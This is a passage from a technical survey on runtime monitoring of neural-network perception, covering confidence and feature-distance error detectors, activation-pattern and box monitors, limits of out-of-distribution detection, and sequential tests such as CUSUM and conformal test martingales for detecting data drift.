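The adaptive monitors in the previous section need the true outcome of each forecast, but a network that labels road signs in camera images may never receive the correct label. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that a perception monitor therefore has to detect errors indirectly. It can compare the output with a second sensor, physical laws or earlier frames. It can also check the network itself, looking at how confident the output is and whether the internal activity resembles that seen on the training data. A monitor that works this way judges each input separately and can stop a doubtful prediction before the system acts on it.

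### Confidence in the output

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its last layer gives each class a raw score *z*, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this method for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs, but warned that the probability is misleading on its own. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat, and noted that it was useful for text and speech as well as images.

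Softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, always divides 100% among the classes the network was trained on. An input that belongs to none of them can therefore still get nearly all of the probability assigned to one class. Suppose a network trained to recognise three road signs gives them raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Only the differences between the scores matter, so 14, 11 and 10 would give the same percentages. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labelled about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability of at least 95%.

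One remedy is to divide all raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 3 lowers the 93.6% in the example to 61.3%. In the clothing experiment, the same temperature and a threshold of 60% filtered out many clothing pictures without hurting performance on digits. Another remedy is the energy score, based on log Σ e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>, which keeps the overall size of the raw scores. Its values of about 4.1 and 14.1 distinguish the two sets of scores above.

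### Distance in feature space

The layers before the last one compute features, which are lists of neuron values that summarise the input. Inputs of the same class tend to have similar features, so an input whose features are far from those of every known class is suspect.

The monitor can measure how many standard deviations a neuron's current value lies from its training average. If the values follow a bell curve, 99.7% lie within three standard deviations of the average. Cheng and colleagues consider that assumption arbitrary and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only 88.9% within that range.

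Checking neurons one by one misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes these into account:

*M*(*x*)² = min<sub>*c*</sub> (*φ*(*x*) − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*φ*(*x*) − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)

Here *φ*(*x*) is the list of features, *μ<sub>c</sub>* is its average for class *c*, and Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. The minimum selects the nearest class.

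Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input that gives them the values (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. An input that gives them (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, although each neuron is still 2 away from its own average. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computes such distances at several layers and combines them with learned weights. Before measuring, the method also alters the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class.

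### Records of neuron activity

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software, preferred monitors that assume nothing about how the features are distributed. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons are active for each class and treat anything outside the record as suspect:

1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again and watch one of its last layers.
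2. For each correctly classified image, they write 1 for every neuron with a value above zero and 0 for every other neuron. This string is the image's activation pattern.
3. They store a separate set of patterns for each class.
4. They add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most *γ* positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.
5. In use, the monitor looks up the new input's pattern in the set for the class that the network has predicted. If the pattern is missing, the monitor raises an alarm.

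Suppose the layer has four neurons, and the training set contains three images of stop signs:

| Training image | Neuron values | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0 | 1010 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0, 0.6, 0.1 | 1011 |
| 3 | 1.1, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1010 |

The record contains 2 of the 16 possible patterns. It grows to 8 with *γ* = 1 and to 14 with *γ* = 2. With *γ* = 3 it contains all 16, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

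On–off patterns don't record how active a neuron is. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) therefore stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These ranges form a box. Here, the first neuron ranges from 0.7 to 1.1, the second is always 0, the third ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the fourth ranges from 0 to 0.1. The next table compares the two monitors on four new inputs that the network labels as stop signs.

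| New input | Pattern | Distance to nearest stored pattern | Pattern monitor, *γ* = 1 | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1010 | 0 | accepts | accepts |
| 3.0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1010 | 0 | accepts | rejects |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0 | 1110 | 1 | accepts | rejects |
| 0, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0110 | 2 | rejects | rejects |

A box accepts any combination of values within its ranges, even one that never occurred in training. To reduce this problem, Henzinger and colleagues sort the training values of each class into clusters and draw a separate box around each cluster. Engineers can enlarge boxes that are too tight. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% eliminated false alarms.

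Box monitors also need less computation than pattern monitors. A box monitor covering four layers took 2 seconds to check 10,000 digit images, while a pattern monitor on one layer took 17 seconds. On a layer of 84 neurons, the pattern monitor ran out of memory. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka avoid the memory problem by monitoring only the neurons that most influence the output.

Their results on handwritten digits show how much depends on *γ*. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, or 119 in every 10,000.

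| *γ* | Alarms per 10,000 images | Alarms on misclassified images | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

A larger *γ* makes each alarm more likely to indicate an error, but more errors go undetected. For stop signs in a set of German traffic signs, *γ* = 3 triggered alarms on 4.6% of images, and the network had misclassified just over half of those.

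Both monitors offer a guarantee that involves no probabilities. An alarm from the pattern monitor means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues argue that this guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify, but a prediction can still be right when the alarm sounds or wrong when it doesn't. Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for boxes that no further input of a known class could enlarge. With such boxes, an alarm means that the input does not belong to the predicted class. However, no finite set of images can confirm that the boxes meet this condition.

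In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combined clusters with ranges that cover about 95% of each neuron's values, so that a few outliers no longer widen the ranges. They counted an alarm as a success only if the network had made an error, and set each monitor to raise no alarm on 90% of the correctly classified familiar images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the combined monitor caught 21.7% of the network's errors on familiar images. An earlier version without clusters caught 10.8%, barely more than the 10% that random alarms would catch at that setting. A monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance caught 24.2%. On traffic signs, the combined monitor caught 49.9% of errors.

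### When familiarity and correctness diverge

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that such monitors should be tested on how well they detect inputs the network handles incorrectly, because a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions. They call the set of inputs a network handles correctly its scope. They reject the test most researchers have used, which measures how well a monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

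Suppose a network makes 45 errors on 900 familiar images and 40 errors on 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject all 100 unfamiliar images. It would catch 40 of the 85 errors, miss the other 45 and discard 60 correct predictions.

Familiarity is also hard to define. One network in Guérin and colleagues' study classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they raised the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't show where the images stop being familiar.

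To measure the effect of the mismatch, they combined three familiar image sets with nine unfamiliar ones each and tested two networks on every combination, which gave 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images were of three kinds:

- **Novel classes.** The correct answer is not on the network's list. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no class for dogs.
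- **Altered images.** Brightness, blur or coarse pixels change the picture but not the correct answer.
- **Adversarial images.** An attacker has made small changes designed to cause an error.

Guérin and colleagues knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images belonged to novel classes, every rejection was justified because the network could not have classified them correctly. But the detector still caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario, because the network also erred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered or adversarial, the detector caught a smaller share of the errors and rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

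They then compared six real monitors, including the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor. The ranking depended on whether they counted unfamiliar images or errors. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the usual test. They also found that engineers should leave misclassified training images out of the record, because doing so raised the box monitor's average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no increase in unjustified alarms.

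Testing monitors on unfamiliar data is still useful. Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2022 study, recommend testing a monitor on every kind of threat that a safety analysis identifies, because its ability to catch errors may vary by threat. They warn that adversarial inputs in particular are likely to fool general-purpose monitors.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Confidence scores measure uncertainty, which can be high for a familiar input, such as a digit that looks like both a 3 and an 8. Distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are, but a classifier may give an unfamiliar object ordinary features. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs did not remove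 the problem.

### Three monitors for one runway detector

The runway study by Dario and colleagues separates monitors by what they check. Monitors of the operational design domain check whether the system is in its intended conditions. Out-of-distribution monitors compare only the input with the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors check the network's internal values or output for signs of error. By these definitions, the softmax, Mahalanobis, pattern and box methods are all out-of-model-scope monitors, although researchers have usually presented them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. An anomaly inside the network may come from a strange input or from a poor interpretation of a normal one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two causes.

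For the runway detector, the domain monitor checked only the landing cone from the first section. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-scope monitor was a box monitor built only from correct detections. The network erred on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table breaks down the combined result from the first section by monitor, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

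| Monitor | Errors caught, % of all images | Correct results rejected, % of all images | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

If the monitors had rejected images at random, about 20% of the rejected images would have contained errors. Only the model-scope monitor did clearly better than that, while the domain and out-of-distribution monitors did barely better. The combined gain comes close to the sum of the separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because the gains from random rejections would add up in much the same way.

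The results changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With added noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected practically every image. This eliminated nearly all undetected errors but also discarded many correct predictions, since the network was still right on 68% of images at the mildest noise level. The model-scope monitor, by contrast, missed 94% of the network's errors under the strongest noise, when the network erred on 81.6% of images. They attribute this to the fact that noise that disturbs the network also disturbs the values the monitor reads. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the model-scope monitor on the rest.

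### Why no detector works for every unfamiliar input

A detector's designers have examples of familiar inputs but cannot collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) examined whether any algorithm can succeed under these conditions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

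They consider a collection of possible situations, each with its own distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if one algorithm *A* satisfies the following condition in every situation in the collection:

E[*R*(*A*(*S*)) − inf<sub>*h*</sub> *R*(*h*)] ≤ *ε*(*n*), where *ε*(*n*) → 0 as *n* grows

*S* is a training set of *n* familiar examples, and *R*(*A*(*S*)) is the risk of the detector that the algorithm builds from it. inf<sub>*h*</sub> *R*(*h*) is the lowest risk that the permitted detectors can reach or approach. The algorithm's risk must therefore get arbitrarily close to this value as the training set grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

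Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this if the collection includes all possible distributions. For example, suppose each input is a single number, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. In one situation, the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, so the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1. In another, they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, where they outnumber the familiar ones two to one, so the best detector rejects that range. The training data are the same in both situations, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. Accepting the range from 0 to 0.5 adds 25 percentage points of avoidable risk in the second situation, and rejecting it adds the same amount in the first. Any compromise adds at least 12.5 points in one of them, however large the training set.

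Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs causes the problem in this example, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even without overlap, because unfamiliar inputs might lie in the gaps between the training examples. This holds even under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the required number of examples differ from one situation to another.

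Further restrictions make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance *τ* from every familiar one, the detector can accept all inputs within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. For images, which have thousands of dimensions, filling that region could take impossibly many examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtained positive results for non-overlapping distributions with sufficiently smooth densities.

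Detectors may still work in practice despite these theorems. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training set. They conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different settings instead of expecting a universal one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks partly because the benchmark data happen to have favourable properties.

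### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Current benchmarks support this. Researchers divide unfamiliar images into "far" ones, which differ obviously from the training set, and "near" ones, which resemble it. A common measure is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. A lower share is better, and a detector that guessed at random would accept 95%.

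*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports this measure for a network trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain near images, and iNaturalist contains far ones.

| Detector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.9% | 61.2% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| RMDS++ (a Mahalanobis variant) | 84.1% | 51.1% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
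| ASH | 95.7% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 70.0% | 41.9% | 15.2% | 39.2% |

The new score had the best average, but it still accepted 70% of the unfamiliar images in the hardest set. ASH did no better than chance on this network, although *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists it among the state-of-the-art methods. A detector's published results may therefore not hold for another network.

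Models trained on both images and text have made far images much easier to detect. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports a method that accepted only 4.3% of them on average. But near images remain hard even for these models. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 60.9% of the NINCO images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes several existing detectors as strongly biased towards particular datasets, and its own method is not the best on every dataset.

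Scores that detect unfamiliar inputs well are not necessarily good at detecting errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple probability scores detected misclassified images best. In convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the inputs grew less familiar. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore evaluates pairs of scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for likely errors, each with its own threshold.

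An alarm about one image doesn't show that conditions have changed, because unusual images also turn up in normal use. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest that frequent unseen patterns could alert developers to drift, but developers need a test on the whole stream of data to decide how many alarms indicate drift.

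## How can drift in a data stream be detected without a flood of false alarms?

The pattern monitor in the previous section, with *γ* = 1, flagged about 2% of ordinary digit images. If that share rises to 6%, the data may have drifted, or a run of unusual images may have arrived by chance. Developers usually want to check for drift continually.

Sequential tests can limit the overall chance of a false alarm however long monitoring continues, because their guarantees already allow for a check after every observation. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day makes false alarms accumulate. At the 5% level, each day without drift has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over 90 independent daily tests is 1 − 0.95<sup>90</sup>, or about 99%. Dividing the 5% by 90 and testing each day at the 0.056% level brings the total back to 5%, but only if monitoring stops after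 90 days. Over three years, the chance of a false alarm reaches 46%.

### CUSUM and the average run length

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the best-known sequential test, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954 for quality control. It updates a running total of the evidence for a shift:

*W<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + ln(*q*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)/*p*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)))

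Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the observation *x<sub>t</sub>* before and after the shift. In the digit example, a flagged image adds ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10 to the total, and an unflagged one subtracts 0.042. The total never drops below zero, so a long normal period cannot create a deficit that later evidence must offset.

CUSUM raises an alarm when its running total reaches a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold to give an acceptable average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm if no shift occurs. A threshold of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 observations. With that threshold, seven flagged images in quick succession would set off the alarm. If the share of flagged images rose to 6%, the alarm would come after roughly 250 images.

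At ten images a second, a camera network processes 1,000 images in less than two minutes, so this setting could cause hundreds of false alarms a day. Raising the average run length to a day, or 864,000 images, requires a threshold of 13.7. The detection delay only roughly doubles, to about 500 images, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the run length.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is close to the best possible test by this standard. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that the best test has the smallest worst-case expected delay among all tests with the same average run length. CUSUM approaches this minimum as the permitted run length grows. But the result assumes that engineers know both *p* and *q*, and they rarely know in advance how their data will change.

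Even with a long average run length, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if the data never change. If a manufacturer monitors 1,000 cars separately, each with an average run length of one year, the fleet will produce about three false alarms a day. An anytime-valid test instead limits the probability that a monitor will ever raise a false alarm. With a limit of 1% per car, the manufacturer can expect at most ten false alarms from the fleet, however long the cars remain in service.

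This stricter guarantee makes detection slower. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) built a test of each kind from a running estimate whose error margins hold at all times with high probability. Their anytime-valid test raises an alarm when the latest range of plausible values no longer overlaps an earlier one. They consider it too conservative because, when the normal period before the shift is long, the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of that period's length. Their second test also computes ranges backwards from the newest observation, so that old data do not swamp recent changes. It reacts faster but controls only the average run length.

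### Betting that the data have changed

A conformal test martingale is an anytime-valid test that does not require *p* or *q*. It borrows the ranking idea of conformal prediction and treats the evidence for a shift as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. In the version that Prinster and colleagues describe, the monitor takes these steps:

1. It gives each new observation a score for how unusual it looks. One possible score is the entropy of a classifier's output probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure.
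2. It ranks the new score among all scores so far. The *p*-value is the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. A small *p*-value means an unusually high score.
3. The gambler, who starts with a wealth of 1, bets on the next *p*-value before seeing it.
4. The monitor multiplies the wealth by the result of the bet.
5. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm.

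If the scores are exchangeable, a new score is equally likely to take any rank. The *p*-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

A gambler who expects unusually high scores can use the bet 1 − (*p* − 0.5), which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 at *p* = 0 and by 0.5 at *p* = 1. Without a shift, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. If the data shift and every new score has a *p*-value of 0.05, each observation multiplies the wealth by 1.45. With *α* = 1%, the alarm threshold is 100. The wealth is 86 after 12 observations and 125 after 13, which sets off the alarm.

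The false-alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For a wealth *M<sub>t</sub>* that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, it states that

P(*M<sub>t</sub>* ≥ 1/*α* for some *t*) ≤ *α*

Suppose the gambler plans to stop playing as soon as the wealth reaches 100. No stopping plan can make a series of fair bets profitable on average, so the expected wealth remains at most 1. A chance above 1% of reaching 100 would push the expected wealth above 1, so the chance is at most 1%. This limit holds for any number of bets, so developers can check the wealth after every observation for as long as they like.

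The gambler can also change the bet over time, provided that each bet depends only on earlier *p*-values. Prinster and colleagues split the wealth between betting on small *p*-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and adjust the split as data arrive. The software library MAPIE provides two ready-made tests of this kind, compared in its *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*. One reacts mainly to an excess of small *p*-values. The other estimates the whole distribution of *p*-values and so detects more kinds of change, but it needs a warm-up period.

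### How shifted data can hide a shift

The standard test adds every new score to the pool it uses for ranking. After a shift, the pool fills with shifted scores, so later ones look less unusual. Suppose the monitor starts with 100 normal scores, and every score after the shift is higher than all of them. The table shows how the evidence from each new score weakens.

| Shifted scores already in the pool | Average *p*-value of the next one | Average multiplier for the bet 1 − (*p* − 0.5) |
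|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 900 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

A shift this extreme would set off the alarm before the evidence faded, but a milder one might not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated shifts that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. When the shift came early in deployment, only a small fraction of the tests detected it. When the shift was present from the first observation, the wealth did not grow at all, because the data all came from the same shifted distribution and were therefore exchangeable, leaving the test no change to detect.

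Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, keep shifted scores out of the pool by ranking every new score against a fixed set of normal reference scores. This creates another problem because the reference set is only a sample. Suppose its 100 scores happen to be slightly high on average. New scores from the same distribution might then have an average *p*-value of 0.53 instead of 0.5, which is a typical deviation for a sample of that size. A gambler who noticed this could keep betting on large *p*-values and reach a wealth of 100 after about 850 observations, even though the distribution had not changed.

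Shaer and colleagues prevent such false alarms by charging a penalty on every bet. The wealth is multiplied by

1 + *κ*(*η*(*p* − 0.5) − |*η*|*ε*), where *ε* = √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*))

The number *η* sets the direction and size of the bet. An algorithm learns it from earlier *p*-values. The constant *κ* keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. The penalty rate *ε* is an upper limit on the ranking error that a reference set of *n* scores can cause. This limit fails for at most a share *δ* of possible reference sets.

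With 1,000 reference scores and *δ* = 10%, the penalty rate is 0.039. The gambler can profit in the long run only if the average *p*-value is below 0.461 or above 0.539. With 100 reference scores, the average must be below 0.378 or above 0.622, so the test cannot reliably detect subtle shifts. Shaer and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. It was faster than the standard test when it had at least 500 reference images. They also proved that the test will eventually detect any lasting shift large enough to outweigh the penalty, a guarantee the standard test lacked.

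The false-alarm guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because it holds only if the limit on the ranking error is correct for the reference set used. With *α* = 5% and *δ* = 10%, the overall bound on the probability of a false alarm is therefore 14.5%.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the penalty by calculating the exact probability of each rank. The *n* reference scores divide the number line into *n* + 1 slots. If nothing has changed, the probability that the *t*-th new score falls into a given slot is

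(1 + number of earlier new scores in that slot)/(*n* + *t*)

Three reference scores divide the range of possible scores into four slots, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the top slot, the second new score has a 2/5 probability of falling there too and a 1/5 probability of falling into each of the others, because the first suggests that the top slot covers a larger share of the distribution than expected. A gambler who bets at odds set by these probabilities faces a fair game, so the false-alarm bound is exactly *α*.

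The exact calculation helps most when reference data are scarce. Kuang and Xia used 20 to 50 ordinary CIFAR-10 images as the reference set, then fed the monitors heavily corrupted ones. The table shows how many corrupted images it took for 80% of runs to raise an alarm.

| Reference images | Standard test | Fixed reference set with penalty | Exact rank probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | not reached in 5,000 | 28 |
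| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

All three tests in the table bet on whether new scores tend to be higher or lower than the old ones, so they can miss a shift that moves scores equally in both directions. In one simulation where the scores' average stayed the same but their standard deviation grew by half, these tests detected almost none of the shifts within 1,000 observations. A bet on how far each score's rank lies from the middle detected nearly all of them. Kuang and Xia suggest splitting the initial wealth equally between the two kinds of bet, which leaves at least half the wealth the better one would have earned alone.

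They also proved that a small reference set limits how well drift can be detected by any test that controls false alarms for all possible distributions. With enough new observations, the test can estimate the new distribution precisely, but its information about the old one still comes only from the reference set. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and shift by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference scores and *α* = 5%, no such test can have more than a 72% chance of ever detecting the shift.

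### Shifts that come after a long normal period

Deployed networks often work normally for months before anything changes, and during that time the gambler tends to lose money. A fair bet multiplies wealth by 1 on average, but a gain followed by an equal percentage loss leaves less than the original wealth. With the bet 1 − (*p* − 0.5), a gain at *p* = 0.05 followed by a loss at *p* = 0.95 leaves 1.45 × 0.55 = 0.80 of it. On normal data, this bet typically shrinks wealth by about 4.4% per observation.

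After 4,000 normal observations, a gambler who always made this bet would typically have about 10<sup>−79</sup> of the initial wealth. If every *p*-value then fell to 0.05, the gambler would need about 500 observations to reach a wealth of 100, compared with 13 if the shift came at the start. An algorithm that learns when to bet loses much less. Shaer and colleagues reduce the losses further by cancelling any bet below a chosen size, but a high cut-off delays the first bets after a shift. The best cut-off depends on when the shift will come, which is unknown.

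Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid this choice by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler holds cash until then and so loses nothing during the normal period. The gambler who starts at observation *s* receives the share

*π<sub>s</sub>* = ln 2 · (1/ln(*s* + 1) − 1/ln(*s* + 2))

The first gambler receives 37% of the wealth and the second 13%. The shares shrink slowly enough that late starters still have a useful amount, and all the shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the combined wealth. Some earlier methods instead gave every new gambler a full unit of wealth. The total starting wealth therefore grew with each new gambler, and these methods could control only the average run length.

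The gambler who starts at observation 4,001 receives about one part in 397,000 and must multiply that share by about 40 million to bring the total to 100 without the other gamblers. If the share grows by a factor of 1.45 per observation, this takes 48 observations instead of 500.

Each gambler also has to learn how to bet, which Liu and colleagues treat as an investment problem with three assets: cash, a bet on high *p*-values and a bet on low ones, with both bets subject to the penalty of Shaer and colleagues. They use a universal portfolio, which the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1991. It averages all fixed ways of dividing money among the assets, giving more weight to those that would have earned more so far. After *m* observations, its wealth is at least 1/(2*m* + 1) of what the best fixed division would have produced. The method has no settings to tune, so developers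 choose only *α* and *δ*.

Liu and colleagues compared this restarting portfolio with the earlier test of Shaer and colleagues. In one simulation, the scores followed a bell curve and rose by one standard deviation at the shift. The earlier test had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. The restarting portfolio detected 90% of these late shifts within 72 observations, while the earlier test needed 245.

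The difference was similar on images. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones, the restarting portfolio had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier test. After 8,000 clean images, the restarting portfolio detected 82% of the shifts within 100 images, while neither the earlier test nor the standard one detected any that quickly. For shifts after only 125 clean images, however, both older tests were faster with 1,000 reference images. They place no bets during a warm-up period, so they avoided early losses.

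The restarting portfolio is hard to run for long periods because the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of observations, even with a fast algorithm that reduces the computation. Liu and colleagues report computing times for up to 12,000 observations, which a neural network processing ten camera images a second would reach in 20 minutes. For longer use, developers could monitor only a sample of the images, but detecting drift would then take longer.

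### Why late shifts must take longer to detect

Even the restarting portfolio detects a shift more slowly after a longer normal period, but its delay grows only with the logarithm of that period's length. Liu and colleagues proved that no anytime-valid test can do fundamentally better, even if it knows the distributions before and after the shift.

The proof works by dividing up the permitted false alarms. Suppose a test has to detect any shift between observations *t* and 2*t* within *d* observations, with a probability of at least one half:

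1. Divide the observations from *t* to 2*t* into blocks of length *d*. There are about *t*/*d* of them.
2. If no shift occurs, the probabilities of a false alarm in the separate blocks add up to at most *α*. At least one block therefore has a probability of *αd*/*t* or less.
3. Suppose a shift occurs at the start of that block. The probability of an alarm there now has to be at least one half, and only the *d* observations in the block can account for the increase.
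4. The average evidence in each of these observations is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, which is the average of ln(*q*/*p*) after the shift and the same quantity that CUSUM adds up. A large increase in the probability of an alarm requires a large amount of evidence, so *d* has to be at least roughly ln(*t*/(*αd*))/(2 KL).

Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the average delay. For every large *t*, there is a shift time between *t* and 2*t* for which the expected delay is at least

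((1 − *α*)²/(4 KL)) · ln(*t*/*α*)

minus a term that grows much more slowly. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) had already proved a logarithmic bound for monitoring that ends after a fixed number of observations. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also finds a logarithmic cost for not knowing when the shift will start.

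For large shifts, this unavoidable extra delay is small. Suppose the normal period grows from 4,000 observations to 4 million, with *α* = 5%. If the scores follow a bell curve and shift by one standard deviation, KL is 0.5 and the main term of the bound grows by about three observations. If they shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, KL is 0.005 and the same term grows by about 310.

This bound does not apply to tests that control only the average run length, because they do not have to keep the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit forever. CUSUM's worst-case delay is the same whether the shift comes after an hour or a year. If an engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, developers may prefer CUSUM or a similar test. If an alarm takes a whole fleet out of service, the longer delay of an anytime-valid test may be worth accepting.

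## How can harmful drift be told apart from harmless drift?

The drift tests in the previous section raise an alarm whenever a network's scores change, even if the network performs as well as before. A hospital whose patients become slightly younger might then take a sound sepsis predictor out of service. To react only to harmful shifts, a monitor must compare the network's current risk, such as its error rate, with the risk measured before deployment. This requires labels (correct answers) for at least some of the network's predictions.

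### Testing whether the risk has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed such a test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They argue that you cannot tell whether a shift is harmful from its type alone. In one example, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes are so far apart that a good classifier still separates them.

Their test counts a shift as harmful when

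*R̄<sub>t</sub>* > *R*<sub>0</sub> + *ε*<sub>tol</sub>

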